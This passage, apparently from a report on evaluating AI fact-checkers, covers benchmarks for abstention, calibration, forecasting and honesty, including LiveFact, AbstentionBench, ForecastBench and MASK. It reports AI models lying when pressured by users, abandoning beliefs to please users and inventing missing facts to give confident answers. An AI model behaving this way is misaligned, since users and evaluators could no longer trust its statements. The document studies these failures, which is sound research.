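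Xu and colleagues measure caution by the "reasoning gap", which is a model's early accuracy on the evidence-based key minus its early accuracy on the final-truth key. They describe Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has a gap of 38 points, as "uncertainty aware". But always answering "ambiguous" would give a gap of about 51 points, larger than any model's, so the measure cannot show whether a model recognizes uncertainty or just answers "ambiguous" out of habit.

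The overall ranking has the opposite bias. It averages 12 scores, including early accuracy on the final-truth key, which rewards a model for guessing before the evidence exists. Qwen3-235B-A22B comes first with 72.4, ahead of GPT-5.2 with 71.5. Averaging only the six scores on the evidence-based key would put GPT-5.2 ahead of Qwen3-235B-A22B, 76.0 to 74.0.

### How far to trust LiveFact

LiveFact's main weakness is that o4-mini wrote the claims with access to the headline and all the evidence, including articles published after the event. It also wrote the short background note that models receive at every cut-off. Later knowledge could therefore leak in through the note or the wording of a claim.

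The scores give some reason to suspect this. A model that correctly judged all 694 claims that were decidable at the earliest cut-off and called the rest ambiguous would score about 49% on the final-truth key. OpenAI's open-weights gpt-oss-120b scored 55.8%. Some of the difference may come from reasonable guesses based on partial evidence, and Xu and colleagues warn that a high score here can reflect guesses about how plausible a claim sounds.

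The line between "fake" and "ambiguous" also depends on how o4-mini wrote the claim. For a story about three Chinese astronauts stranded in orbit, the fake claim was that a leaked bulletin showed they had used over 65% of their emergency oxygen. The ambiguous claim was that China had delayed a docking by 45 minutes to suit prime-time television. A reader of the news could not confirm or refute either. They are labelled differently because o4-mini had instructions to fabricate details for fake claims and to add things that are hard to verify, such as hidden motives, for ambiguous ones. A model could learn to recognise the two styles without weighing any evidence.

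The evidence is also thin because, to respect copyright, Xu and colleagues keep only each article's title, source and date. They collected these with date-limited searches, which can return pages published after the cutoff. The researchers also checked the labels themselves.

These limits affect the benchmark's most interesting finding about GPT-5.2. Of the 1,390 claims labelled fake on the day of the event, the model classified 1,157 as fake, 147 as ambiguous and only 3 as real. It returned nothing for the other 83, which Xu and colleagues attribute to safety filters triggered by words about wars and political leaders. Its coverage was therefore 83%, and its selective error was under 0.3%.

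Xu and colleagues treat the 147 answers of "ambiguous" as excessive caution. Their example is a claim that a senior US diplomat had privately demanded that Israel free exactly 200 Palestinian prisoners. GPT-5.2 answered that the coverage did not clearly corroborate this. Xu and colleagues say the evidence explicitly ruled the demand out, but a private demand might not appear in any headline, and the model had little besides headlines. "Ambiguous" seems a reasonable answer to claims of this kind. The 83 blank replies are harder to defend because they give the user no information.

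The choice of cut-offs also limits the test. Three days before an event, most of the claims could not yet have been made, so that cut-off partly tests whether a model will try to predict the news. The day of the event is much closer to when the claims are made, but by then the evidence already settles nearly every claim it will ever settle. Only 109 more claims are ambiguous on that day than three days later. LiveFact therefore has few claims that people are already repeating but nobody has yet settled, which is the state that matters most for rumours.

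### Does reasoning training make models answer too often?

*Reasoning models* write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that this makes them worse at noticing that a question has no answer yet. Their benchmark, AbstentionBench, combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and measures how often a model abstains when it should. A typical question is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without the dog's weight.

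They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention fell by 24% on average after the reasoning training, even on mathematics and science questions. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally recognise when a problem has no solution but fail to say so. If this is right, the problem is less the reasoning than which final answers training rewards. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the same, because the training of reasoning models usually rewards correct answers to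 questions that have one.

The result may not apply to all reasoning models. The direct comparison covers only two pairs of models from 2024 and 2025, and giving OpenAI's o1 more reasoning effort had mixed effects. The program that decided whether a reply was an abstention agreed with human labels only 88% of the time. Later reasoning models also differ widely in how often they abstain, so reasoning does not have to reduce abstention. Kalai and colleagues note that o4-mini answers almost every question in their factual test and gets over three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors.

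LiveFact adds only weak evidence. At the earliest cut-off, the reasoning models gpt-oss-120b and Kimi-K2-Thinking scored 62% and 58% on the evidence-based key, well below GPT-5.2's 81%. But these models differ in many other ways, so the gap can't be attributed to reasoning.

AbstentionBench sorts its questions into six groups, two of which resemble unsettled claims. "Answer unknown" covers questions with no agreed answer, and it was the only group on which leading models did well. "Stale" covers questions whose answers may have changed since training. On one stale dataset, models that were better at answering questions tended to be worse at abstaining. So these models were better at recognising that nobody knows the answer than that their own knowledge was out of date, which is consistent with the flat denials of Maduro's capture.

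Both kinds of model abstained more often, without many needless abstentions, when a system prompt (standing instructions given before the user's question) described when to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that this improves the underlying reasoning. Moon's results support that doubt, because a model can abstain more often when invited to without getting better at choosing when to abstain.

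### Guessing after an empty search

Yao and colleagues also split the invented news stories into individual claims and had GPT-4 check the claims from GPT-4o's stories using Google results. With these results, GPT-4 left far fewer claims without a verdict. It gave more correct verdicts but also more wrong ones, partly because many of the search results were irrelevant or of poor quality.

The model also tended to give a verdict when the search returned nothing. It became more likely to answer even though it had gained no document to read. Yao and colleagues suggest that the empty result alone was enough to prompt a guess.

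Answering "false" because a search found nothing is sometimes justified, since a lack of reports is evidence when the reporting and reach premises hold. One of the invented stories described a volcanic eruption near Worcester, Massachusetts, and finding no reports of it is an excellent reason to answer "false". Another described a free rave in a particular park in Watertown, a small city in the same state. A real rave might have left no trace that Google could find, so an empty search is weak evidence against it, and the model should answer "I found nothing either way".

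A good test would therefore include both kinds of claim and check whether the model treats them differently. Yao and colleagues found that models judged claims from local news less accurately than claims from national news, but they don't report how accurate GPT-4's verdicts were after empty searches. GPT-4 is old by late-2026 standards, and newer models may handle empty results better. An evaluator can easily check this by giving a model an empty results page.

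### What silence costs

The threshold rule gives abstaining a score of 0, as though silence neither helped nor harmed the user. Suppose instead that abstaining is worth $v$, which may be negative, and that an error costs $L$. Answering is then better than abstaining when

$$p>\frac{L+v}{1+L}.$$

With $L=3$ and $v=0$, the threshold is 75% as before. If silence leaves people believing a harmful rumour, $v$ might be $-1$, and the threshold drops to 50%. If silence is as bad as an error, the threshold is zero and the model should always guess. NewsGuard's combined failure rate counts silence as equal to an error, which seems too harsh on the first day of a claim. A confident error from a chatbot can spread the rumour further then, while "not confirmed yet" gives the user a reason to wait.

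An abstention can also be useful if it says what is known, which sources have not addressed the claim, and what would settle it. If that information is worth 0.4 points to the user, the confidence needed for a verdict rises to 85%, because a verdict must now be worth more than 0.4 points on average. Tests that give every abstention the same score don't reward including this information.

One error may also do more harm than the other. If a rumour says a dam is about to burst, wrongly calling it false could kill people, while wrongly calling it true causes a needless evacuation. If a model loses 99 points for the first error and 1 for the second, it should say "false" only if it is more than 99% sure, but "true" if it is more than 50% sure. Otherwise it should give no verdict, though it should still tell people to move to higher ground while officials check.

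Too much caution makes a model less useful. When Moon's models were offered "I abstain", they answered fewer than one in ten questions, though they were right on more than 80% of those they answered. Few people would keep using a fact-checker like that, and some would presumably switch to a less careful one. How confident a model should be before it answers depends on what the user will do with the answer, and the model often lacks that information. It can partly solve this problem by stating how likely the claim is to be true, so that users can apply their own threshold.

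## Stating and scoring confidence

A percentage helps only if the reader knows what it measures. If a model answers "70%" when asked about a rumour, the figure could be the chance that the rumour is true, the chance that someone will confirm it by a certain date, or a rating of the evidence's quality.

### What "70%" can mean

Suppose a former employee posts that a small bakery last week replaced the butter in its biscuits with palm oil. The employee seems to know the factory, and palm oil is cheaper, so a sensible judge might put the chance that the claim is *true* at 70%.

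The chance that someone will *confirm* it by the end of the month is much lower. Say that if the switch happened, there is a 20% chance that the firm or a newspaper confirms it, and if it didn't, there is no chance that a reliable source does. The chance of confirmation is then 0.7 × 0.2, or 14%. If the firm also has a 30% chance of disproving the claim if it is false, the chance of a refutation is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. That leaves a 77% chance that the claim is still unsettled at the end of the month.

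The *strength of the evidence* is separate from the probability and has no natural percentage scale. The evidence here is weak, because the 70% depends on one post, and a laboratory test of a single packet would move the estimate close to 0% or 100%. By contrast, the evidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads is excellent.

Confusing the strength of the evidence with the probability that a claim is true can reverse an answer's meaning. A model that answers "I am 20% confident" because it found only one post may still rate the claim as probably true, but most readers will take the answer to mean that the claim is probably false. An evaluator who scores the 20% as a probability of truth makes the same mistake.

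As it searches, the program in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* updates a record with a probability, a separate confidence level, the evidence on each side and the questions still open. Keeping this record raised the scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash by 3.0 and 2.0 points on a 100-point scale, but it did not clearly help GPT-5.4.

### The Brier score

For a single claim, the Brier score is $(f-o)^2$, where $f$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false. Lower is better. If the claim has a chance $q$ of being true, a model that reports $f$ can expect a score of

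$$q(1-f)^2+(1-q)f^2=q(1-q)+(f-q)^2.$$

The model cannot do anything about the first term on the right, which comes from the uncertainty of the claim itself. The second term is zero only when $f=q$, so the model gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually holds. Scores with this property are called *strictly proper*. For a claim with a 70% chance of being true:

| Stated probability | Expected Brier score |
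|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.30 |

Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome means the model scores best by reporting its actual confidence. If the penalty were the unsquared gap, a model that was 70% confident would have an expected penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%, so it would do best by reporting certainty.

Honest forecasts get the best score on average, but gambling can give a forecaster a better chance of coming first on a leaderboard. Paleka and colleagues give the example of someone who in 2023 forecasts American politics in 2025 and considers the presidential election a coin flip. The forecaster could pick one winner and base every other forecast on that guess. This lowers the expected score, but half the time the guess is right and the results are excellent. Rumours about a single event are linked in the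 same way, so a test needs claims about many unrelated events.

### Why calibration is not enough

Of the resolved PHEME threads, 70% proved true. A program that gave each one a 70% chance of being true would be perfectly calibrated but useless to anyone who wanted to know which rumours to believe.

Compare three programs on 100 claims, 70 of them true:

- The first says 70% about every claim. It is perfectly calibrated and its Brier score is 0.21.
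- The second says 90% about 50 claims, of which 45 are true, and 50% about the other 50, of which 25 are true. It is also perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0.17 because it has partly separated true claims from false ones.
- The third says 80% about every true claim and 20% about every false one. Its Brier score is 0.04, by far the best, although it is badly calibrated, since everything it rated at 80% came true.

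The third program has the worst calibration, but its fault is the easiest to fix, because a user who noticed the pattern could read 80% as "true" and 20% as "false".

Brier scores depend heavily on which claims are judged. If only 8% of the claims are true, as in professional fact-checks, a program that always says 8% scores 0.07. That looks three times as good as the first program's 0.21 but takes no more skill. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* found that question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variation in scores. Two models' Brier scores are therefore hard to compare unless both models judged the same claims.

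### Claims that never resolve

All these scores require claims to resolve, and true and false claims may not be equally likely to do so. Suppose a model gives each of 100 claims a 50% chance, and 50 are true. Over the next year, 90% of the true claims resolve but only 60% of the false ones, perhaps because negatives are harder to prove.

| | True | False | Total | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
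| All claims | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| Resolved | 45 | 30 | 75 | 60% |
| Unresolved | 5 | 20 | 25 | 20% |

The evaluator sees only the 75 resolved claims. The model gave each one a 50% chance of being true, and 60% of them came true, so it looks underconfident even though it was perfectly calibrated. The Brier score has the same bias. On the resolved claims the model scores 0.25, while a model that had said 60% for every claim would score a better 0.24. A developer who trained on these scores would teach the model to overstate the chance that a claim is true.

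In general, if a share $a$ of true claims and a share $b$ of false ones resolve, the odds of truth among resolved claims are $a/b$ times the odds among all claims. Here $a/b$ is 1.5, so claims that should get 20% confidence appear to come true 27% of the time, and those that should get 80% appear to come true 86% of the time.

Scoring early can make the settled claims a less representative sample. In the simple model of the PHEME rumours, true rumours resolve faster, so about 90% of the rumours settled within five hours are true, compared with 70% of all rumours that are eventually settled.

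Forecasting tests can have this problem too. Paleka and colleagues give the example of the question "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?", asked in 2021. By 2025 it had resolved as "no", but it could not have resolved as "yes" before 2026. A model that knows it is taking a test in 2025 can therefore infer the answer from the question's presence on the test. At least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset they examined, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early in this way.

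Large calibration studies usually cover only resolved questions. One in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* analysed about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), the forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Leaving out unresolved questions probably matters less for forecasting platforms than it would for rumours, because platforms normally give each question a deadline.

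### Bounds, weights and deadlines

The most cautious remedy is to report *bounds*. In the example, 45 claims proved true and 25 are unknown, so between 45% and 70% of the 100 are true. The model's 50% lies inside that range, so the evaluator cannot conclude that it is underconfident. For PHEME, with 103 of 330 threads unverified, the range is 48% to 79%. Bounds assume nothing about the unknown claims, but they are often too wide to rank models. For example, if a model gave 90% to an unknown claim, its Brier score on that claim is 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it is false.

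*Weighting* gives a single number. If the evaluator knows that 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones resolve, each resolved true claim can stand for 1/0.9 claims and each resolved false one for 1/0.6, which restores the original 50 of each. But the evaluator can't calculate those two rates from the data without knowing how many of the unresolved claims are true. Weighting by topic or country instead works only if true and false claims within the same topic or country are equally likely to resolve, which is in doubt.

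It would be better to investigate a random sample of the unresolved claims. If the evaluator checked 10 of the 25, they would find about two true ones and could estimate that about five of the 25 are true. This costs money, and some claims will remain unresolved no matter how much work the evaluator does.

The third remedy is to ask a question with a *fixed date and rule*, such as "Will the firm or a national newspaper confirm by 31 March that the recipe changed?" Every such question gets an answer, because silence counts as "no". But the question is now whether someone will confirm the claim, rather than whether it is true. The right average answer becomes 45% in the example of 100 claims and 14% for the biscuits. If the question doesn't make this change clear, a model may give its probability that the claim is true and score badly.

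For comparing models, asking whether a claim will be confirmed by a fixed date seems the best of the three options, since every claim can be scored and nobody has to guess at resolution rates. But it also tests the model's knowledge of journalists and companies, not only of the claim. An evaluator who cares about truth could ask for the probabilities of both confirmation and truth, score the confirmation forecast on every claim, and report bounds on the score for the truth forecast. Asking for both also provides a consistency check, because confirmation can't be more likely than truth as long as reliable sources don't confirm false claims.

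### Tests whose answers do not exist yet

Forecasting benchmarks use fixed dates and rules. Unlike tests built from old claims, they also ensure that the answer can't be in the training data or a search result, because it doesn't exist yet when the model makes its forecast.

The best-known one is *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024). It releases a new set of questions from nine sources every two weeks. *Market questions* come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where people bet on an event or estimate its probability. *Dataset questions* come from templates applied to regularly updated data. One example is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. Each dataset question asks for forecasts at eight horizons, from seven days to ten years. Teams get the questions 24 hours before the deadline, which leaves little time to game them.

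Market questions can stay open for years. Until one resolves, Karger and colleagues score each forecast by its squared distance from the crowd's latest forecast on the site. They reason that crowds move towards the truth as the resolution date approaches, so they keep unresolved questions in the test. Until a question resolves, this scoring rewards agreement with the crowd even when the crowd is wrong.

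*LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the evidence that models receive. It uses one program to collect dated news about each target, such as an election or a share price. Two other programs check each item independently, and it stays only if both accept that it is genuine and agree on when it became public. The models then forecast from the remaining items. With this news, proprietary models improved their event forecasts by 25% over forecasts made without news.

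LEAF uses events from after the models' training cutoffs, but its news searches can return later articles, so the protection is weaker than ForecastBench's. Specialists who audited 500 tasks found later information in 8.6% of them without the two checkers and 1.6% with them. Tan and colleagues also ran share-price tasks from before the cutoffs, where the models' relative performance gain was 147% higher on average than on new data. With the live approach, as Ma and colleagues point out, questions can't easily be reused once they resolve, and web pages keep changing, so it is hard to tell whether a later model is better or just had easier questions.

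### AI and human forecasters in 2026

When ForecastBench began in 2024, *superforecasters* (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) clearly beat every model. The best models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, did about as well as the median member of the public.

That gap has now closed or nearly closed. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the leading system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (p = 0.41), as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. An earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had extrapolated that parity would come in November.

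A p-value of 0.41 means the data are consistent with equal accuracy but don't establish it. The comparison is also indirect, because the superforecasters answered one set of questions in 2024 and the systems answered others later, with the institute adjusting for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that this is an extrapolation, that the superforecasters worked under severe time pressure and not in teams, and that the resolved questions lean towards short horizons and data series, which suit AI. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but its criticisms of the design are fair.

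Metaculus compares people and bots on the same questions, which avoids the extrapolation. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. In the 2026 results, four of the ten professionals still individually outscored every bot.

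Scores on market questions need careful interpretation because models usually see the market's price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated the score a forecaster would get by repeating that price. The calculation uses the *Brier Index*, $100\times(1-\sqrt{B})$, where $B$ is the difficulty-adjusted Brier score. Always forecasting 50% scores about 50, and perfect forecasts score 100.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
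|---|---|
| ForecastBench's baseline models, price hidden | 51.5 |
| The same models, price shown | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

The baseline models would have done better by copying the price than by making their own forecasts. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None demonstrably beat it after correction for the number of tests, though Cassi and the superforecasters came close. Dominus also notes that the superforecasters' published index fell by 4.7 points in four months although their forecasts had not changed, because the index depends on the whole pool of questions. Scores from different months are therefore not comparable.

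The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people, but most entries on the leaderboard provide no information beyond the market price.

### What carries over to rumours

Judging a rumour about the past is like forecasting because the judge has incomplete evidence and will learn the answer later, if at all. The same scoring rule applies, as does the practice of recording a judgement before the truth is known. Skill at weighing partial evidence should also carry over to some degree. Judging a rumour about an upcoming event, such as Prince's secret show, is almost the same task as forecasting.

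The biscuit rumour is different because the answer already exists. Somebody at the factory knows it, and a good fact-checker might find it in a customs record or on a new label. The fact-checker's task is to find that answer, which would count as a leak in a forecasting test. A forecasting score therefore gives little information about how well a model finds existing evidence.

People can also hide or forge evidence about the past. The bakery has a reason to keep quiet and a rival has a reason to invent the story, whereas nobody can conceal next month's inflation figure for long. Dataset questions also come with years of earlier values, from which a model can work out how often something happens, but no similar record shows how often small bakeries secretly change their recipes.

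Most rumours have no market price either. In the table, the baseline models without the price were barely better than a coin flip, which suggests how much its absence could matter. Those models lacked the tools that tournament entries use, so the leading systems would probably lose less without a price. Still, "as good as a superforecaster" describes performance on well-drafted questions, half of which come with a crowd's opinion. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says the next problem is to find out how this success decays on less traditional questions. Rumours about the past seem a good way to test that.

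Benchmark developers could run the experiment cheaply. They would collect rumours on the day they appear, record each model's probabilities, and score those probabilities on a fixed later date. For comparison, people would judge the same rumours on the same day as the models.

### Confidence in fact-checking

Research on fact-checking has mostly used cruder measures of confidence than probabilities. *Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, without web search, on 5,000 claims in 47 languages, using questions such as "Is this true?". It counted a reply as confident if it called the claim true or false outright, and classed all other replies as "Other".

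The smaller models were more confident and less accurate. Llama-2-7B gave definite verdicts on up to 88% of the claims and was right on about 60% of those. GPT-4o gave definite verdicts on fewer than 40% of the claims but was right on up to 89% of those. Qazi and colleagues compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which less competent people overrate their ability, and worry that organisations with little money will end up with the overconfident models.

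Of the 5,000 claims, 59% were false, so a program that called every claim false would have matched the accuracy of the small model, Llama-2-7B.

But the study measures how often a model gives a verdict, which is coverage, so it does not show that the small models *believed* they were right more often. The study counted a reply of "probably false" as "Other", together with refusals, so a model that expressed its uncertainty well would have looked unconfident. Qazi and colleagues chose this measure because models' own confidence figures have proved unreliable. That is a fair reason, but it leaves the calibration of those figures untested.

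OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, was an exception to this pattern. It gave definite verdicts on 72% of the claims, and 84% of those verdicts were correct, so it judged about 60% of all the claims correctly. GPT-4o gave definite verdicts on fewer than 40% of the claims and judged at most 36% correctly. A model can therefore be more decisive and still be accurate. All nine models are old by late-2026 standards. The claims date from 2009 to 2023, so the training data may have included many of the correct verdicts.

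The larger models were also less confident about claims from the Global South, giving 22% to 28% fewer definite verdicts on them than on claims from the Global North. GPT-4o's definite verdicts were only slightly less accurate on the Global South claims, and the difference was not statistically significant, so the main disadvantage for users in those countries was getting no verdict.

A better test for new claims would have the model state a probability for each claim and compute the Brier score once the claims resolve. The Brier score does not measure whether the stated probability matches the model's internal confidence.

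### What readers take the words to mean

Chatbots mostly express doubt in words, which readers have to translate into rough probabilities. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) combines earlier studies of how people do this. On average, people take "very likely" to mean 85%, "quite likely" 72%, "somewhat likely" 59% and "not likely" 21%.

The averages don't show how much people disagree about what words such as "likely" mean. In a 1982 study, the middle half of the answers for "likely" ranged from 55% to 85%. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* puts the usual reading of "likely" at 60% to 80%, but cites numerous studies in which context changed that reading significantly.

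*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compared several language models with human norms from 20 studies and found that the models attach higher numbers to expressions of probability than people do. Suppose a model uses "likely" to mean 80% and the reader takes it to mean 70%. By the formula above, the misreading adds only 0.01 to the reader's expected Brier score, but it can still change a decision, for instance if the reader acts only on claims that are at least 75% likely.

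Developers can train models to use confidence words as people understand them. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) assigns a phrase to each range of model confidence, using an analysis of how people interpret 35 expressions from "impossible" to "definite". The phrases match people's average interpretation, but individual readers still interpret them differently, so it seems safer to print the number next to the word.

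"Unconfirmed" is harder, because it describes the evidence without giving a probability. The biscuit rumour, at 70%, and a wild story, at 2%, are both unconfirmed. Readers seem to take such labels as a warning. *When Facebook, Twitter flag posts as 'unverified,' readers listen* (2021) reports a University of Kansas study in which people paid attention when a site labelled an article "unverified" or "suspicious", and one of the researchers said that such flags immediately raise scepticism. That helps if the article is false, but on the PHEME rumours the same label would have made readers doubt many true reports. The study concerns labels on social media, and researchers seem to have paid much less attention to "unconfirmed" in a chatbot's answer than to "likely".

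Medical researchers have struggled for longer with how to describe the strength of evidence. Griebenow, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) note in *Evidence-informed language* that there is still no generally accepted way to put it into words. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* tested summaries of a trial in which wearing glasses may have slightly reduced the risk of catching COVID-19. It concludes that "not very confident" is probably easier to understand than the technical "moderate uncertainty", although the differences were modest. More Norwegians than Americans thought the evidence was very unsure.

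For the claim about the biscuits, a model could write: "This is probably true (about 70%). I found only one anonymous post, so my estimate could change quickly, and I don't expect anyone to confirm the claim this month." The reader then knows the probability, the strength of the evidence and the prospect of confirmation, without having to infer all three from the word "unconfirmed".

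## Testing honesty without an answer key

A model may rate the claim that a bakery switched to palm oil as "probably true (about 70%)", and nobody may ever find out whether it did. An evaluator can still check whether the answer is honest, because honesty depends on whether the answer matches the model's belief, and both exist as soon as the model answers.

Testing a model's honesty requires knowing what it believes, which the evaluator has to infer from its other answers. This works only if the model has a reasonably stable belief about the claim and some way of asking reveals it. The test must also not change the belief. If a question meant to tempt the model into lying also gives it new information, a changed answer may be honest.

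These assumptions are unreliable. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) measured the confidence of Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weights model, both from the probabilities behind the first word of its answer and from the figure it stated in words. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. The sums were off by 0.293 with the first method and 0.122 with the second, so at most one of the methods measured the model's belief correctly. The problem is probably worse for rumours, because a model may have seen only one post about the biscuits, whereas it has seen the capital of France in countless documents.

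Researchers have begun to measure how firmly models hold their answers. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) challenges a model repeatedly with prompts such as "Are you sure about that?", while *Who Flips?* (2026) shows it counter-arguments without any social pressure. If a model's confidence in a rumour drops from 70% to 40% because someone sounded doubtful, the model either had no firm belief or gave way to please the user, whereas a good argument should lower its confidence.

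### Asking with and without pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when nothing is at stake. Each of the 1,500 cases concerns a proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The model first gets a realistic task, such as writing a press statement, in which a false answer would suit the user better. Separately, the researchers ask it about the proposition three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no.

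A second language model then identifies the position the first model takes in each reply, and a program compares these positions. If the neutral answers agree with one another and the answer under pressure contradicts them, the case counts as a lie. If the neutral answers conflict, the case counts as "no belief" rather than a lie. Ren and colleagues use the true poverty rate only for a separate accuracy score, not for this comparison.

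The table gives the results for four of the models, with a last column worked out from the other figures.

| Model | Honest | Lied | Evaded or had no belief | Lies as a share of clear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 67% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 82% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 49% |

The main score in *The MASK Benchmark* is 100% minus the share of lies. The tiny Llama 3.2 1B scores as more honest (87%) than Claude 3.7 Sonnet (73%), mostly because it seldom took positions that could be compared. In a forum discussion of the paper, a reader proposed counting only honest answers and lies. A co-author replied that an appendix already leaves out the cases without a belief. Without those cases, models trained with more computing power still tended to lie more, although the link was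 weaker.

Two checks suggest that the procedure is at least partly valid. The researchers labelled 150 cases by hand, and their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. After removing the pressure, they also asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statement had been true, and its answers agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the clear cases.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) is more critical of MASK. In its tests, a language model that read the full conversations often judged answers to be lies when MASK had labelled them "honest". MASK checks only whether the answer contradicts one chosen sentence, so an answer that misleads in some other way can pass. The paper says this matters less for MASK's original purpose of comparing how readily different models lie.

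Later models' scores vary widely. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b an honesty score of 88.3% and the Code World Model about 45%. A forum post, *smarter models lie less*, puts Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking at 95% on the main score and warns that the benchmark is close to its ceiling. It also objects that evasive answers count in a model's favour.

It is unclear how far a good score carries over to other settings. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), the MASK scores of 12 models did not significantly predict how often they won as the impostor in a social deduction game. But with so few models, only a correlation stronger than about 0.58 would have been significant, and winning such a game shows skill at deceiving rather than willingness to lie to users.

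MASK can't be applied to the claim about the biscuits as it stands. Ren and colleagues deliberately left out debated and newly discovered claims, and their "no belief" rule would discard many honest answers about a rumour. Suppose a model that is 70% confident says "true" in 70% of its neutral answers. All three answers would then agree only 37% of the time, so the benchmark would usually record no belief. An evaluator should instead ask for a probability several times, both with and without pressure, and check whether pressure shifts it by more than it normally varies between repeated answers.

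The pressure must not carry evidence either. Ren and colleagues avoid prompts that claim "new evidence suggests" something, but this is hard with a rumour, because people with a motive to apply pressure often know something about it. If the bakery's owner asks for a reassuring statement and adds that the recipe never changed, the denial is itself weak evidence. Suppose the owner is half as likely to say this if the recipe did change as if it didn't. An honest model that put the probability of a change at 70% should then lower it to 54%. A fall to 5% would be hard to explain by the denial alone.

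A model can also sincerely repeat a falsehood that it has just read. Material that builds up in a conversation can change what a model believes, as *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) describes, and a neutral question asked afterwards will bring out the new belief. To tell credulity from lying, the evaluator can ask before the model reads the post, after it, and once more under pressure:

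| | Before the post | After the post, neutral | After the post, under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and careful | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| Honest but credulous | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Dishonest | 10% | 15% | 90% |

Only the last row shows a failure of honesty. The comparison would still miss a model that tells everyone the same lie, because its neutral answers would also be lies.

### Checking that probabilities fit together

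Some sets of answers cannot all be right, whatever the facts turn out to be. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* to test models on questions that no human can grade. For instance, a model that gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup had to give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage.

The simplest check is to ask a model for the probability of a claim and, in a fresh conversation, the probability of its negation. Suppose it gives a 70% chance that the bakery switched to palm oil and a 45% chance that it did not. The total is 115%, so at least one answer is wrong, although the check cannot show which. Someone who could bet against the model at those odds would sell it two tickets, one for 70 cents that pays $1 if the bakery switched and one for 45 cents that pays $1 if it did not. They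 would collect $1.15 and pay out $1 in either case.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turn this guaranteed profit into a score. They assume a market whose prices move as people trade. If the model gives $p$ to the claim and $q$ to its negation, the violation is

$$V=-2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)\,q}\right).$$

If a model gives a claim a 70% probability and its negation 45%, its inconsistency score is 0.024. The limit is 0.01, so the pair fails. Answers of 50% and 60% total ten points more than 100% and score roughly 0.01. Answers of 89% and 1% are also ten points off, but they score 0.057 because a bettor loses more from an error near certainty.

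Models often fail this check. Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-4 was more than 20 points off on 10.9% of 175 pairs, and GPT-3.5-turbo on 52.6%. Paleka and colleagues set a stricter limit, and OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed 52% to 58% of their negation pairs. The problem persists in newer models. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 with web search had a mean squared gap of 0.047, equivalent to being about 22 points off on every pair.

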